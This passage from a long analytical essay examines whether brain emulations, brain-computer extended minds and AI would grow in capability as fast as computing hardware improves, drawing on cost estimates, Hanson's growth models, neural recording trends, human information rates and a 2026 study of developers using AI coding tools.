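The number of emulated minds that can run is the available computing resources, C, divided by the amount each mind needs, c. C grows when chips improve or budgets rise, and c shrinks when programmers find a more efficient way to run the same brain. The calculation applies separately to arithmetic, memory and electricity, and the lowest of the three results is the limit.

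Running more copies of an emulation avoids most of the limits on speeding one up. Processors that share one emulation have to exchange spikes at every step, whereas two emulations on separate machines need to communicate only as much as two colleagues would. In terms of Amdahl's law, almost all the work of running separate copies is parallel.

The first emulations would still be few. Based on the 2025 report's figures, one emulation would fill the memory of 16,000 to 32,000 H100s, costing about $420 million to $830 million at 2025 prices. The $60 billion spent on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025 would have bought enough H100s for roughly 70 to 140 emulations. If the chips lasted five years, each emulation would cost about $90 million to $190 million a year, including electricity.

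Servers, networks and buildings would add to this, and more detailed neuron models would add far more. Suppose, then, that the first emulation costs $1 billion a year to run. To compete for skilled office work, it might have to cost $100,000. The number of halvings required is

log₂(1,000,000,000 / 100,000) ≈ 13.3,

which takes about 27 years if the cost halves every two years. It takes 23 years at the 1.7-year rate of recent AI chips and 49 years at the 3.7-year rate that Coyle and Hampton measured for GPUs. Chips of the present kind may never get that far. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the energy limit leaves room for computing to become about 2,300 times cheaper than it was in 2023, which would bring a $1 billion emulation down to about $435,000 a year. The remaining factor of four would have to come from better programs.

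### Savings from better programs

AI has become cheaper much faster than chips have. *The Price of Progress*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, reports that the price of achieving a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributes about a threefold fall to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition between providers. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis of language model prices found falls ranging from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The results vary widely partly because they depend on the task and level of performance chosen, and the fastest falls may not last.

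Even the lowest of these figures would greatly shorten the forecast for emulations. If better algorithms cut the cost by two-thirds each year, on top of the 49% annual gain in chip performance per dollar, the $1 billion emulation would reach $100,000 in about six years instead of 23. Anyone who applies AI's price trend to emulations is assuming that emulation algorithms will improve this quickly, which they probably won't.

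An AI developer can replace a network with a smaller one trained to get the same score, even if the new network works differently inside. An emulation has to reproduce a particular brain, so its programmers must keep the brain's algorithm and can only look for more efficient ways to run it. AI companies can also serve many users at once from one stored copy of a model. Emulations that learn would each need their own computer memory, because each would change its own synapses.

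Large reductions in computing and memory are still possible. If the electrical detail inside each neuron doesn't matter, programmers could replace the roadmap's electrophysiology model with its spiking model and cut the computing from 10²² operations a second to 10¹⁸. That factor of 10,000 equals the whole reduction in the example above. Deleting the weakest half of the synapses would halve the memory needed for synapses, and deleting the weakest nine-tenths would cut it tenfold, though nobody has shown that a brain would behave the same afterwards. Storing numbers with 16 bits instead of 32 would reduce requirements by up to another factor of two.

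Each of these is a single step, so a forecast should count it only once. The estimate of 16,000 to 32,000 chips already assumes fairly simple neuron models, so simplifying them further would do little to lower the cost of an emulation. Specialised chips could bring a longer series of improvements, since present hardware is still far less efficient than a living brain. But engineers would have to design, manufacture and pay for chips that few other customers wanted.

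Programmers could go further and train a compact network to imitate the emulation. Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second is a ten-thousandth of the 10¹⁹ for a simple synapse-by-synapse simulation, which suggests that the network could need far less computation. But a network that matched a person's answers for a few minutes might still remember, learn and change its mind differently over a year. At some point the network is an AI system that has learned from a person, and the case for emulation no longer applies to it.

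If the price of AI falls fivefold a year and the cost of an emulation halves every 1.7 years, then after five years the price of AI will have fallen by a factor of about 3,100 and the cost of an emulation by a factor of less than eight. An emulation that initially cost the same as an AI doing the same work would by then cost about 400 times as much. To be hired, it would need to offer something the AI could not, such as the memories or judgement of a particular person.

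### Hanson's economy of copies

Economists care about copying because it removes a limit on growth. A company can build more machines in a year, but it can't produce more skilled adults that quickly, so each extra machine has fewer workers to run it and adds less to output. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, modelled what happens when machines can also be the workers. He started from a standard equation for output,

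Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ,

where A is the level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. The exponents set how much each input contributes. Labour is the sum of human workers and machine workers, who may be emulations or any other machines that can do a person's job. While computers are expensive, nobody builds machine workers. Once computers are cheap enough, investors build them until another machine worker earns no more than another ordinary computer.

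Let a be the yearly growth of technology, h the growth of the human population and d the rate at which computer prices fall. Before machine workers arrive, the economy grows at

(a + αh + γd) / (1 − β − γ),

and afterwards at

(a + (α + γ)d) / (1 − β − α − γ).

Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02, with technology growing 1% a year, population growing 1.5% a year and computer prices halving every two years. The first formula gives growth of 4.3% a year, so output doubles every 16 years. The second gives 45% a year, so output doubles every 18 months. If some work stayed exclusively human, for example because customers valued a human waiter, and α fell to 0.05 rather than zero, output would double every 27 months.

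These results depend heavily on how fast computer prices fall. If prices halved every 3.7 years instead, the second formula would give growth of 26% a year. If prices stopped falling, growth in the model would return to 4.3%, the rate before machine workers arrived, although ten halvings at Hanson's original rate would already have multiplied output about eight-thousandfold. The model is also sensitive to its exponents. Hanson reports that raising them by 20% cuts the doubling time to under six months.

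Hanson later predicted much faster growth. In *Brain emulation economies* (2015), he argues that factories could make hardware for emulated workers as fast as they made the machines those workers would use. Labour and capital would grow together, so neither would face diminishing returns, and the economy might double in a month or less. This argument drops the earlier model's cautious assumption that doubling every input would less than double output.

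If an economy reinvests a share s of its output Y in capital K, and the capital doesn't wear out, K grows at the rate sY/K. Doubling every month requires a rate of 0.69 a month, so an economy that reinvested half its output would have to produce about 1.4 times the value of all its capital every month. Rich countries today own capital worth several years of output, so output per unit of capital would have to rise at least fiftyfold. Abundant labour would raise it, since every factory could run day and night with as many skilled staff as it could use. But chip factories take years to build, and Hanson doesn't show that more workers would shorten this to weeks.

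He also relies on history. By his figures, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every 1,000 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial era, so growth sped up about 250-fold and then 67-fold. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, quoted by the economics website Econlib (2008), he forecast that another such transition would speed up growth 60- to 250-fold, with output doubling in "somewhere from a week to a month". Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months instead. The pattern rests on only two transitions, which is less evidence than Kurzweil had for his series of technologies, and neither transition involved copying workers.

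Hanson's claim about wages is better supported, because it follows from ordinary competition. If an emulation earned more than its hardware cost, someone would profit by running another copy, and copying would continue until falling wages or rising hardware rents removed the profit. He told Gizmodo that the wage for a job would fall to the cost of the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it took to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. In *The Age of Em*, he imagines training one emulation and copying it a million times. A $10 million training programme would then add $10 to the cost of each copy. Employers would have little reason to train anyone but the best candidates, and according to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson expects nearly all emulations to descend from a few hundred to a thousand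 people.

### A late emulation and cheap hardware

The number of emulations at the start depends on which requirement is met last. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined the argument that cheap hardware would soon lead to human-level AI, and Sandberg summarised the reply in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware is the last obstacle, the first human-level machine will need about as much computing as its makers can afford, so they can't run many more, and the population can grow only as fast as hardware does. If software is the last obstacle, computers will have kept improving in the meantime, and the makers can run many copies at once. AI Impacts calls the computing that people could divert to the new software a "hardware overhang", in a piece of that name.

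Sandberg applied the point to emulation, where neuroscience or scanning could cause the delay. Suppose a project can afford the computing for just one emulation, but the neuroscience isn't ready until later. With the same budget, it could then start with 2^n copies, where n is the number of times computing power per dollar doubled during the delay.

| Delay | Copies if computing per dollar doubles every 2 years | Copies if it doubles every 3.7 years |
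|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 10 years | 32 | 7 |
| 20 years | 1,024 | 42 |
| 30 years | 32,768 | 276 |

The overshoot in Sandberg's 2014 simulation is the same effect, measured as the number of emulations a million dollars would buy. He chose that amount because emulations would begin to compete with human workers at about that price. When hardware was the last requirement to be met, a million dollars bought between 0.001 and 1 emulation, and people would have had plenty of warning because emulations of smaller animals would have worked first. When scanning or neuroscience came last, most results were below a thousand emulations, but a tenth of them exceeded 10 quadrillion.

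Those extreme results are not credible as forecasts. Sandberg left the cost of energy out of this version of the model, and in his median projection a dollar's worth of hardware in 2100 performs 7.7 × 10²⁶ operations a second. Without practical reversible computing, that hardware would draw more than 2 megawatts even if each operation erased only one bit at Landauer's minimum energy. The first minute of electricity would cost more than the hardware. A forecast of a few hundred or a few thousand copies is much easier to defend. It requires only that neuroscience take one to three decades longer than chips, and chips have been well ahead of neuroscience so far.

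A large stock of hardware would also let more than one project run the first emulations. A government or company that had bought its computers for AI could switch some of them to emulation within days, as long as it had the scan and the program. The number of emulations would then grow at a rate that depended on how many computers their owners were willing to switch, since they might be earning more from AI.

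### Whether more minds would lead to smarter ones

A million copies of a capable engineer would be no more intelligent than the engineer. Chalmers explains this with the idea of an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve to make more intelligent ones. Having children isn't obviously extendible, because getting better at conceiving them doesn't make them more intelligent. Emulation has the same weakness, because making a copy of a brain more accurate only makes it more like the original. He thinks machine learning, artificial evolution and direct programming are probably extendible, because programmers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm.

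He nevertheless thinks that emulation would help people find an extendible method. Emulations that ran fast or in large clusters might design a better kind of AI much sooner than people could. Researchers might also learn from the simulations how thinking works, or alter an emulated brain to make it more intelligent. All of these routes are possible, but in them emulation would supply researchers and data. The gain in intelligence would come from what the researchers discovered, and the rate of discovery need not follow the rate at which chips get cheaper.

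In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman (2010) suggests searching for such improvements by teaching thousands or millions of copies of one emulation with different methods, testing them all, and using the best as the template for the next round. The same procedure could test changes to the brain itself, such as simulated drugs or surgery. He expects most of these changes to cause impairment or mental illness, but a few successes might be enough, because owners could copy the improved emulations without limit.

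Experiments like this, which human researchers can't run, are the best reason to think that having more emulations could eventually raise ability. They would be slow and expensive at first. At $100,000 a year each, putting a million copies through one year of schooling would cost $100 billion. If emulations ran at about the speed of a human brain, a method that took five years to teach would take five years to test, however many copies took part. Plant and animal breeders face the same limit, since a larger population gives them more to choose from but doesn't make the next generation grow any faster.

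Shulman's other proposals would make copies more productive without making them more intelligent. An owner could save an emulation when it was rested and concentrating, start a fresh copy from that saved state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might increase output severalfold on tasks of under an hour, though he calls it a one-time gain. Copies with the same memories and loyalties could also trust one another more than strangers do, which would save much of the effort that firms spend on contracts and supervision.

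This requires emulations that accept deletion for the sake of their group. Shulman calls such a group a superorganism. He cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a teleporter that destroys the body and builds a copy elsewhere. That is weak evidence about how an emulation would feel when it was due to be deleted, and Shulman notes that the question covers only a person's later self, not other copies. His stronger argument is that competition would select for emulations willing to be deleted. If wages only just cover the cost of hardware, a group that is modestly more productive can outbid everyone else for that hardware, unless laws prevent it.

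### Many researchers working at once

Chalmers's reply and much of Shulman's case assume that a large number of researchers would make discoveries much faster. Sandberg doubts this in his 2010 summary, where he writes that 10,000 people working for one year probably can't beat 1,000 people working on the same problem for ten. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and researchers who work at the same time often duplicate one another. A simple way to represent this is

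R = N^λ × t,

where R is research progress, N the number of researchers, t the time in years and λ a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 there is no penalty for working in parallel. The table takes one researcher working for one year as the unit, and its values of λ are illustrative.

| Researchers and time | λ = 1 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 for ten years | 10,000 | 1,260 | 316 |
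| 10,000 for one year | 10,000 | 631 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 for one year | 1,000,000 | 15,800 | 1,000 |

At λ = 0.7, doubling the number of copies raises the rate of research by 62%, and at 0.5 by 41%. If the number of emulated researchers doubled every two years, research would still speed up exponentially, but its rate would double only every 2.9 years at λ = 0.7 and every 4 years at 0.5. Adding copies of one person might speed up research less than adding ordinary colleagues, because copies share the same training and habits and would tend to try the same ideas first. But they would spend less time explaining things to one another, and an owner could train them in different fields to reduce the overlap.

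Jobs that don't depend on one another avoid most of the penalty. A million emulated accountants can serve a million clients without waiting for each other's results. Hanson's growth forecast relies mainly on such work, so diminishing returns in research weaken it less than they weaken the argument that many emulations would lead to smarter machines.

The software-limited argument also faces a difficulty. Sandberg explains a late arrival by saying that progress needs rare insights, which do not come much faster when more people look for them. If so, that should still be true after the first emulation runs, and a thousand extra copies would also have to wait for insights. He could answer that owners might use the spare hardware to run emulations faster, since a team that thinks ten times as fast gets ten years of thought into one. But this requires greater serial speed, which extra chips can't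 always provide. He might also have overestimated the need for insight. Much of the progress in AI since 2010 came from training larger networks with more computing power, and emulations could use spare hardware to run bigger experiments as well as more copies of themselves.

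## Whether extended brains would share in the trend

Step 4 of the argument concerns people who keep their living brains and connect them to computers. Better chips would improve only the computer's part of the combined mind, because neurons don't get faster when transistors shrink. An extended brain could improve at the pace of computing only if the whole somehow kept up with its faster part.

### Kurzweil's merger and Chalmers's objection

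Kurzweil adds the two parts together. He treats the thinking power of biological brains as more or less fixed, while the power of the machinery attached to them keeps doubling. Kurzweil imagines tiny robots working throughout the brain and expects "an intimate merger" of human and machine intelligence. If the brain has power B and the machine starts with power M and doubles every T years, then after t years the total is

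B + M × 2^(t/T).

Suppose the machine starts with 1% of the brain's power and doubles every two years. It overtakes the brain within 14 years and supplies more than 99% of their combined power after 28. From then on the combined power also doubles about every two years, although the brain has not changed. Kurzweil expects the non-biological part of human intelligence to be trillions of trillions of times as powerful as an unaided mind by the end of this century. That is about 80 doublings, which would take 160 years at that rate.

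Adding the brain's capacity to the computer's makes sense when either can do the other's work, as when two computers share a set of calculations. It doesn't make sense when a task needs both; for example, a faster calculator doesn't help an accountant decide which figures to trust.

Chalmers objects that a mind which keeps a biological core also keeps that core's limits. He thinks biological processing probably has a maximum speed, and that the brain's architecture may limit how well it can think as well as how fast. He therefore expects this kind of brain enhancement to be "at best a first stage in an intelligence explosion". After that, either engineers would replace the core or wholly non-biological systems would overtake it. He doesn't estimate either limit. The speed limit is easier to accept, since neurons take milliseconds to react. The intelligence limit depends on which parts of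 the thinking the brain still has to do.

A brain can be extended without the hardware inside the skull that Kurzweil's merger requires. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that things outside the body can be part of a person's mind if the person uses them in the right way. In their best-known example, a man with Alzheimer's disease relies on a notebook for facts that other people would remember. A phone or an AI assistant could play the same role.

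People can extend their minds in this way without any progress in surgery, and the devices they use already improve with computing. But they still receive all information from the devices through their eyes and ears, and give all instructions by voice or hand. An implant might make that connection faster. Chalmers's objection applies to both external devices and implants, because both leave the brain in place.

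### How much of the work the brain keeps

Under Amdahl's law, the slow part of a process limits how fast the whole can go. If the machine does 90% of the work infinitely fast and the person does the other 10% at the usual speed, the pair is only ten times as fast as the person alone. Most of that gain comes from the first increases in the machine's speed. When the machine does its share ten times as fast as the person would, the pair is 5.3 times as fast as the person alone. Doubling the machine's speed raises this to 6.9, and doubling it again raises it to 8.2, so making the machine four times as fast makes the pair only 55% faster.

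Kurzweil can reply that the person's share need not stay at 10%. He expects the biological share of thinking to shrink, and if it halved every two years, the limit on the pair's speed would double every two years. This reply works mathematically, but it means that the person does less and less. In a job that would take one person an hour alone, a 10% share is six minutes. After twenty years of halving, that share would be about a third of a second.

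It is doubtful whether the result would still be an extended brain. A living brain would still do some of the thinking, but the machine would work almost as quickly without it. Nearly all the growth would come from the machine, so the forecast would be about artificial intelligence. Kurzweil might answer that people would come to regard the machine's thinking as their own, because it had developed around their memories and aims. That could be true, but it concerns personal identity and gives no reason to think the brain itself had become more capable.

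A more persuasive defence is that a small share of the work can still be important. The owner of a company may spend an hour a year deciding what it should do, and the company may then achieve far more than she could alone. An extended brain could work the same way, with the person setting goals and the machine working towards them. The person's choices would have larger effects as the machine improved, but they would become wiser only if the machine helped to make them, which would shrink the person's share again.

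### How fast the connection improves

A machine inside the head can help only as far as it can exchange signals with neurons. In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording measured progress in recording signals from neurons, one side of this exchange. According to *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (2026), they examined 56 studies spanning about five decades and found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled every 7.4 years. At that rate the number grows about eightfold in 22 years, compared with about 2,000-fold if it doubled every two years.

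They predicted that physiologists would be able to record about 1,000 neurons at once within 15 years, and this has largely come true. Researchers now routinely record hundreds to thousands, using thin silicon probes called Neuropixels or microscopes that detect neural activity as light.

Progress may also have sped up. *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) reports that Stevenson had revised the doubling time to six years, and fits new curves to a larger dataset. A curve that allows the pace to change put the current doubling time for electrodes at 3.6 years. When Stevenson repeated the analysis with slightly different models, he got 4.5 to 5.6 years. Recording with light was doubling about every two years, helped by cheap sensors developed for phones and telecommunications, though that estimate could change considerably with more data. Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances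 in Neural Recording*, a page that collects new records, still gives about seven years as the average over five decades.

The table shows how long it would take at each rate to get from 1,000 neurons to the 86 billion in a human brain, which is about 26 doublings.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Time to record a whole human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Stevenson and Kording, 2011 | 7.4 years | 195 years |
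| Stevenson's revision | 6 years | 158 years |
| Stevenson's 2021 analysis | 4.5 to 5.6 years | 119 to 148 years |
| Electrodes, accelerating curve | 3.6 years | 95 years |
| Recording with light | about 2 years | 53 years |

Only the last row matches Moore's law, and it depends on a method that works poorly deep in the brain because tissue scatters light. An extended brain would not need to record every neuron, but if its performance depended on the number of neurons it could reach, then on most of these estimates it would improve a third to half as fast as computing.

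The largest recordings also come from laboratory animals. Sumner Norman, a developer of brain–computer interfaces, wrote in a forum comment that electrode devices suitable for use in people within five years would have hundreds to thousands of channels, or tens of thousands at best. He assumed an average of about one neuron per electrode.

### Ten bits a second

Even a perfect connection might not help much if the brain has little to send. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reviewed nearly a century of measurements and concluded that people take in and act on information at about 10 bits a second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that the rate can be understood as the number of binary decisions a person can make each second.

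They derive it by counting only the differences that matter to a task. An expert typist manages 120 words a minute, or two words a second. English words average about five characters, and because English is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit. The typist's rate is therefore

2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits a second.

How hard the typist strikes each key doesn't count, because it makes no difference to the text. A skilled typist slows down sharply when copying random letters, which suggests that the fingers are not the main limit on typing speed.

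Tests that separate perception from movement give similar results. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in 17.7 bits a second. By contrast, the light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit more than a billion bits a second.

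The figure of 10 bits a second is a rough average. Zheng and Meister's table ranges from about 5 for memorising binary digits to 39 for speech in 17 languages and as many as 50 for recognising objects. This range makes little difference to their main point, that the senses gather a hundred million times as much information as people use. It matters more for extended brains, where a fourfold gain would be worth having.

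Implants have so far fallen short of these rates. Zheng and Meister cite a 2021 device that decoded intended handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits a second, and a 2023 device that decoded intended speech at up to 62 words a minute. By their typing formula, the speech device conveyed about 5 bits a second. Its rate would have to double once to match the typist and about three times to reach their highest figure for natural speech. Devices worn outside the skull do worse. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people conveyed about 5 to 6 bits a second with a mouse and less than 0.5 with Brainfingers, a headband.

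For a paralysed person who can't speak, these implants are a great improvement. Elon Musk wants his implant company, Neuralink, to go further and build a high-bandwidth link that would let people keep up with AI. He complains that communicating through the fingers is too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with the computer at about 10 bits a second, so a telephone would be fast enough.

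Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that this estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". An implant might use these signals to control an artificial limb. But Sauerbrei found the argument convincing for conscious tasks and memories, which Kurzweil and Musk hope to speed up.

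Another reply is that thought may run faster than behaviour. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that people were using their ordinary bodies in all the measurements, which therefore can't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain. But Jiang doubts that an implant could release much of it. A decoder may pick up a word that the person is only considering, or is trying not to say, and the word becomes communication only when the person chooses it. Software can reduce the number of choices by predicting the next word, as phones do, but the person still has to accept or reject the prediction.

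Sending information into the brain has a similar problem. In Jiang's example, a pattern of activity copied from a pianist's brain would have to suit the recipient's hands, muscles and past experience, which differ from the pianist's. Stimulation might help someone learn faster, but they would still need to practise. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could transfer factual knowledge.

The estimated rate of 10 bits per second limits how often a person can steer a machine's work, but not how intelligent an extended brain could be. A chess player who picks one of thirty legal moves conveys about five bits, whether the choice took a second or an hour, and a short instruction can start a great deal of machine work. In the earlier example, where the person's share of an hour's job fell to a third of a second, the person would have time for three or four yes-or-no choices.

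Zheng and Meister accept the exponential trend for computers. They expect machines to excel at every task people now perform, "simply because their computing power doubles every two years". But they think that a person connected to a computer would still work at human speed.

### Developers working with AI

Programmers who use AI already resemble extended brains in Clark and Chalmers's sense, and their employers keep detailed records of their output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer within twelve months. The company measured output in pull requests, which are sets of changes that developers submit for review before they become part of a program. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

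Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average number of pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Not all of this increase was due to AI. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, and their main estimate was that AI raised the number of pull requests by 46%. Using two stricter methods, they found that adoption had an average effect of only 14% to 18%, with weak statistical support, though they think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The pull requests also got larger, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

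The company paid for AI tools without limits and had many new projects, so He and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound for the industry. Results in the earlier studies they cite range from developers finishing isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster to experienced open-source developers working 19% slower.

Output grew much more slowly than spending on AI. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, the main AI tool, rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because some developers were switching from another tool whose cost is not included. Gains were also still increasing with experience when the data ended. Even so, these developers' productivity did not rise in proportion to the computing they bought.

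Human review became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the change, and approved about twice as many without comment. Pull requests written by AI took about 20% longer to get from their first human review to acceptance than comparable ones.

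The company responded by having people do less of the reviewing. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. This is a small-scale version of Kurzweil's solution, in which the human and the AI together speed up because the human does less of the work.

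Similarly, *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, most pull requests written by people together with AI were closed without explicit review. When people do review AI-generated code, it may take more effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code, although He et al. found no such increase at their company.

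He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, nor did they make unusually many bug fixes after AI-written changes. But these measures miss defects that take months to appear and code that becomes harder to maintain. How much further the company can reduce human review depends on whether automated reviewers catch the mistakes people would have caught. Researchers have only begun to test this.

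## Whether more computing yields proportionally more intelligence

Step 5 of the argument is that more computing means more intelligence. The forecast that intelligence will grow as fast as computing depends on a strong version of this step, in which doubling the computing always doubles the intelligence. Extra computing can run the same mind faster, which is the most that better hardware alone could do for an emulation. It can also support a larger mind or a wider search for answers, which is how engineers have mostly used it in AI.

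### Speed and quality

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) calls a human-level mind that merely runs fast "weakly superhuman" and reserves "strong superhumanity" for a mind that is also better in some other way. To show the difference, he imagines running a dog's mind at very high speed and asks, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He suggests the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired it first.

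Running a mind faster can't give it an ability it lacks altogether, but a human mind starts with far more ability than a dog's. People can learn algebra, write down their results and build on them, so a good engineer with a thousand extra years to think could produce a great deal, though perhaps not everything. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) points out that many people have tried and failed to understand linear algebra, and he thinks some probably never could.

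The value of faster thinking also depends on the field. Yudkowsky cites pure mathematics as a field where thinking time is almost the only limit on researchers. Particle physicists have to wait for accelerators, and astronomers who thought twice as fast would be "twice as frustrated about telescope time". He believes most research is closer to mathematics, because most laboratories close at night so people can sleep, while physicists and astronomers schedule every minute of their most expensive equipment.

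This clever evidence shows only that equipment is not scarce at the speed people work now. A laboratory that is busy eight hours a day could work three times as fast before its equipment was in use around the clock. After that, its owners would have to buy more or faster equipment. They would have a strong reason to do so, though some experiments, such as growing a crop, cannot be sped up.

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) compares a mind's speed with that of its surroundings. If both speed up equally, the mind behaves as before and notices no change. If only the mind speeds up, it can think longer about each observation, which should improve its decisions. But it also receives less new information for each hour of its own thought, and there may be a limit to how much it can work out from what it has. The limit comes early in tic-tac-toe, because a player who already knows the perfect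 strategy cannot play better by thinking faster.

Faster thinking can improve the quality of thought somewhat, as extra time on the clock does for a chess player. Adding more thinkers can also help, within limits. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, played one game over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves with advice from strong young players. Yudkowsky reports that the team played far better than its best members could have played alone, but Kasparov still won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky later noted that this evidence is weaker than it looks, because Kasparov was reading the team's discussions during the game.

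### The choice of scale

Length and money have units that everyone accepts, but intelligence does not. Suppose intelligence I doubles every T years on some scale:

I(t) = 2^(t/T).

Someone who prefers the logarithm of that scale will report

log₂ I(t) = t/T,

which is a straight line. Both scales put the same minds in the same order, yet growth is exponential on one and linear on the other. A forecast of exponentially growing intelligence therefore means nothing until the forecaster names the scale.

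Chalmers recognises the problem in his analysis of the intelligence explosion. If the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, he writes, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, "perhaps a logarithmic measure". He therefore accepts only measures that agree well enough with people's intuitive judgements. This is reasonable for his conclusion that machines will become far more intelligent than people. It doesn't help with a claim about growth rates, because people can't judge by intuition whether Einstein was twice or twenty times as intelligent as his neighbours.

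IQ scores do not resolve that question either. Test designers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, at 15, so a score shows where someone stands among other people. Scoring 140 rather than 70 does not make a person twice as intelligent.

Chess ratings show how much the scale matters. The Elo system, which players use to rank themselves, predicts results from the difference d between two ratings. The stronger player's expected score, divided by the weaker player's, is

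10^(d/400),

with a draw counting as half a win for each side. A player rated 400 points higher should score ten points for every one that the opponent scores, and a player rated 800 points higher should score a hundred. A program that gains 40 points a year is improving in a straight line by its rating. By its odds against a fixed opponent, it is improving by 26% a year, which is exponential growth with a doubling time of three years.

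Hutter shows that a change of scale can create an apparent singularity. Suppose perfect chess play has an intelligence, I, of 1, and programs improve steadily towards it. If we instead measure them by 1/(1 − I), a program at 0.9 scores 10, one at 0.99 scores 100, and the score grows without limit as programs approach perfect play. Hutter finds the first scale more sensible, since each program is only slightly better than the one before.

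Hutter also favours a general measure of intelligence that runs from 0 to 1. It averages how well an agent achieves its goals across every kind of environment, giving more weight to simple ones. A score with a maximum can't grow exponentially for long. Hutter still leaves open the possibility of superhuman intelligence, since people may be far below the maximum, and a tiny advantage near the top might be enough to win every contest.

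### Measured returns in five fields

One way to avoid defining intelligence is to measure how much more computing improves results that people care about. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, did this for five fields. They collected historical records of performance and of the computing behind it, and fitted the line

performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing),

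in which b is the gain from ten times as much computing. For oil exploration, they first removed the general trend over time, because companies drill the easiest sites first.

| Field | Measure of performance | Gain from 10 times the computing | Gain from one doubling | Observations | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 73 points | 31 | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 74 points | 104 | 49% |
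| Weather | Error in three-day temperature forecasts | 0.33 °F less | 0.10 °F less | 22 | 94% |
| Protein folding | Match to the true structure, out of 100 | 6.7 points | 2.0 points | 5 | 87% |
| Oil exploration at BP | Share of exploratory wells that succeed | 43 percentage points | 13 percentage points | 33 | 85% |

On these scales, each doubling of computing adds a fixed amount, so exponential growth in computing brings only linear progress. Much of this is due to the nature of the problems. If each chess player has ten possible moves each turn, a program that looks four moves ahead must consider 10,000 positions, and one that looks six moves ahead must consider a million. In weather forecasting, halving the size of the model's cells in all three dimensions takes eight times the computing. Between 1972 and 2017, the forecasters' computing grew by roughly 50% a year, or about a hundred-million-fold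 in total, while the average error of American three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 °F to 3.0 °F.

Some of the evidence is much better than the rest. The result for protein folding depends on five programs, including two versions of DeepMind's AlphaFold, which used new methods as well as more computing. For oil, Thompson and colleagues had planned to study four companies, but two had too few data and they did not trust the records of a third, which left only BP. The line fitted to BP's data also cannot continue far, because the share of wells that succeed cannot exceed 100%. At a fixed level of computing, BP's success rate fell by 14 percentage points a year as the easy sites ran out. Its computing grew by about 70% a year, which on the fitted line raised the success rate by only ten points a year.

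It is also hard to separate the effects of more computing from those of better programs, since both improved over the same years. Thompson and colleagues argue that computing was a cause, because engineers test its effect directly, for example by giving a forecast twice as long to run. They add that owners would not have spent so much more on computers if the extra computing hadn't helped. Both arguments show that computing matters, but not how much of the historical gain it caused.

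In chess, better programs seem to have mattered more than the fitted line suggests. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. Thompson and colleagues cite a study which found that a modern program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 personal computer. This is hard to reconcile with their estimate that everything except computing explains only 12% of the variation in chess performance. Their estimate that each tenfold increase in computing adds 242 points is better supported, since the Deep Blue team had expected about 200 points from each tenfold increase in their machine's speed.

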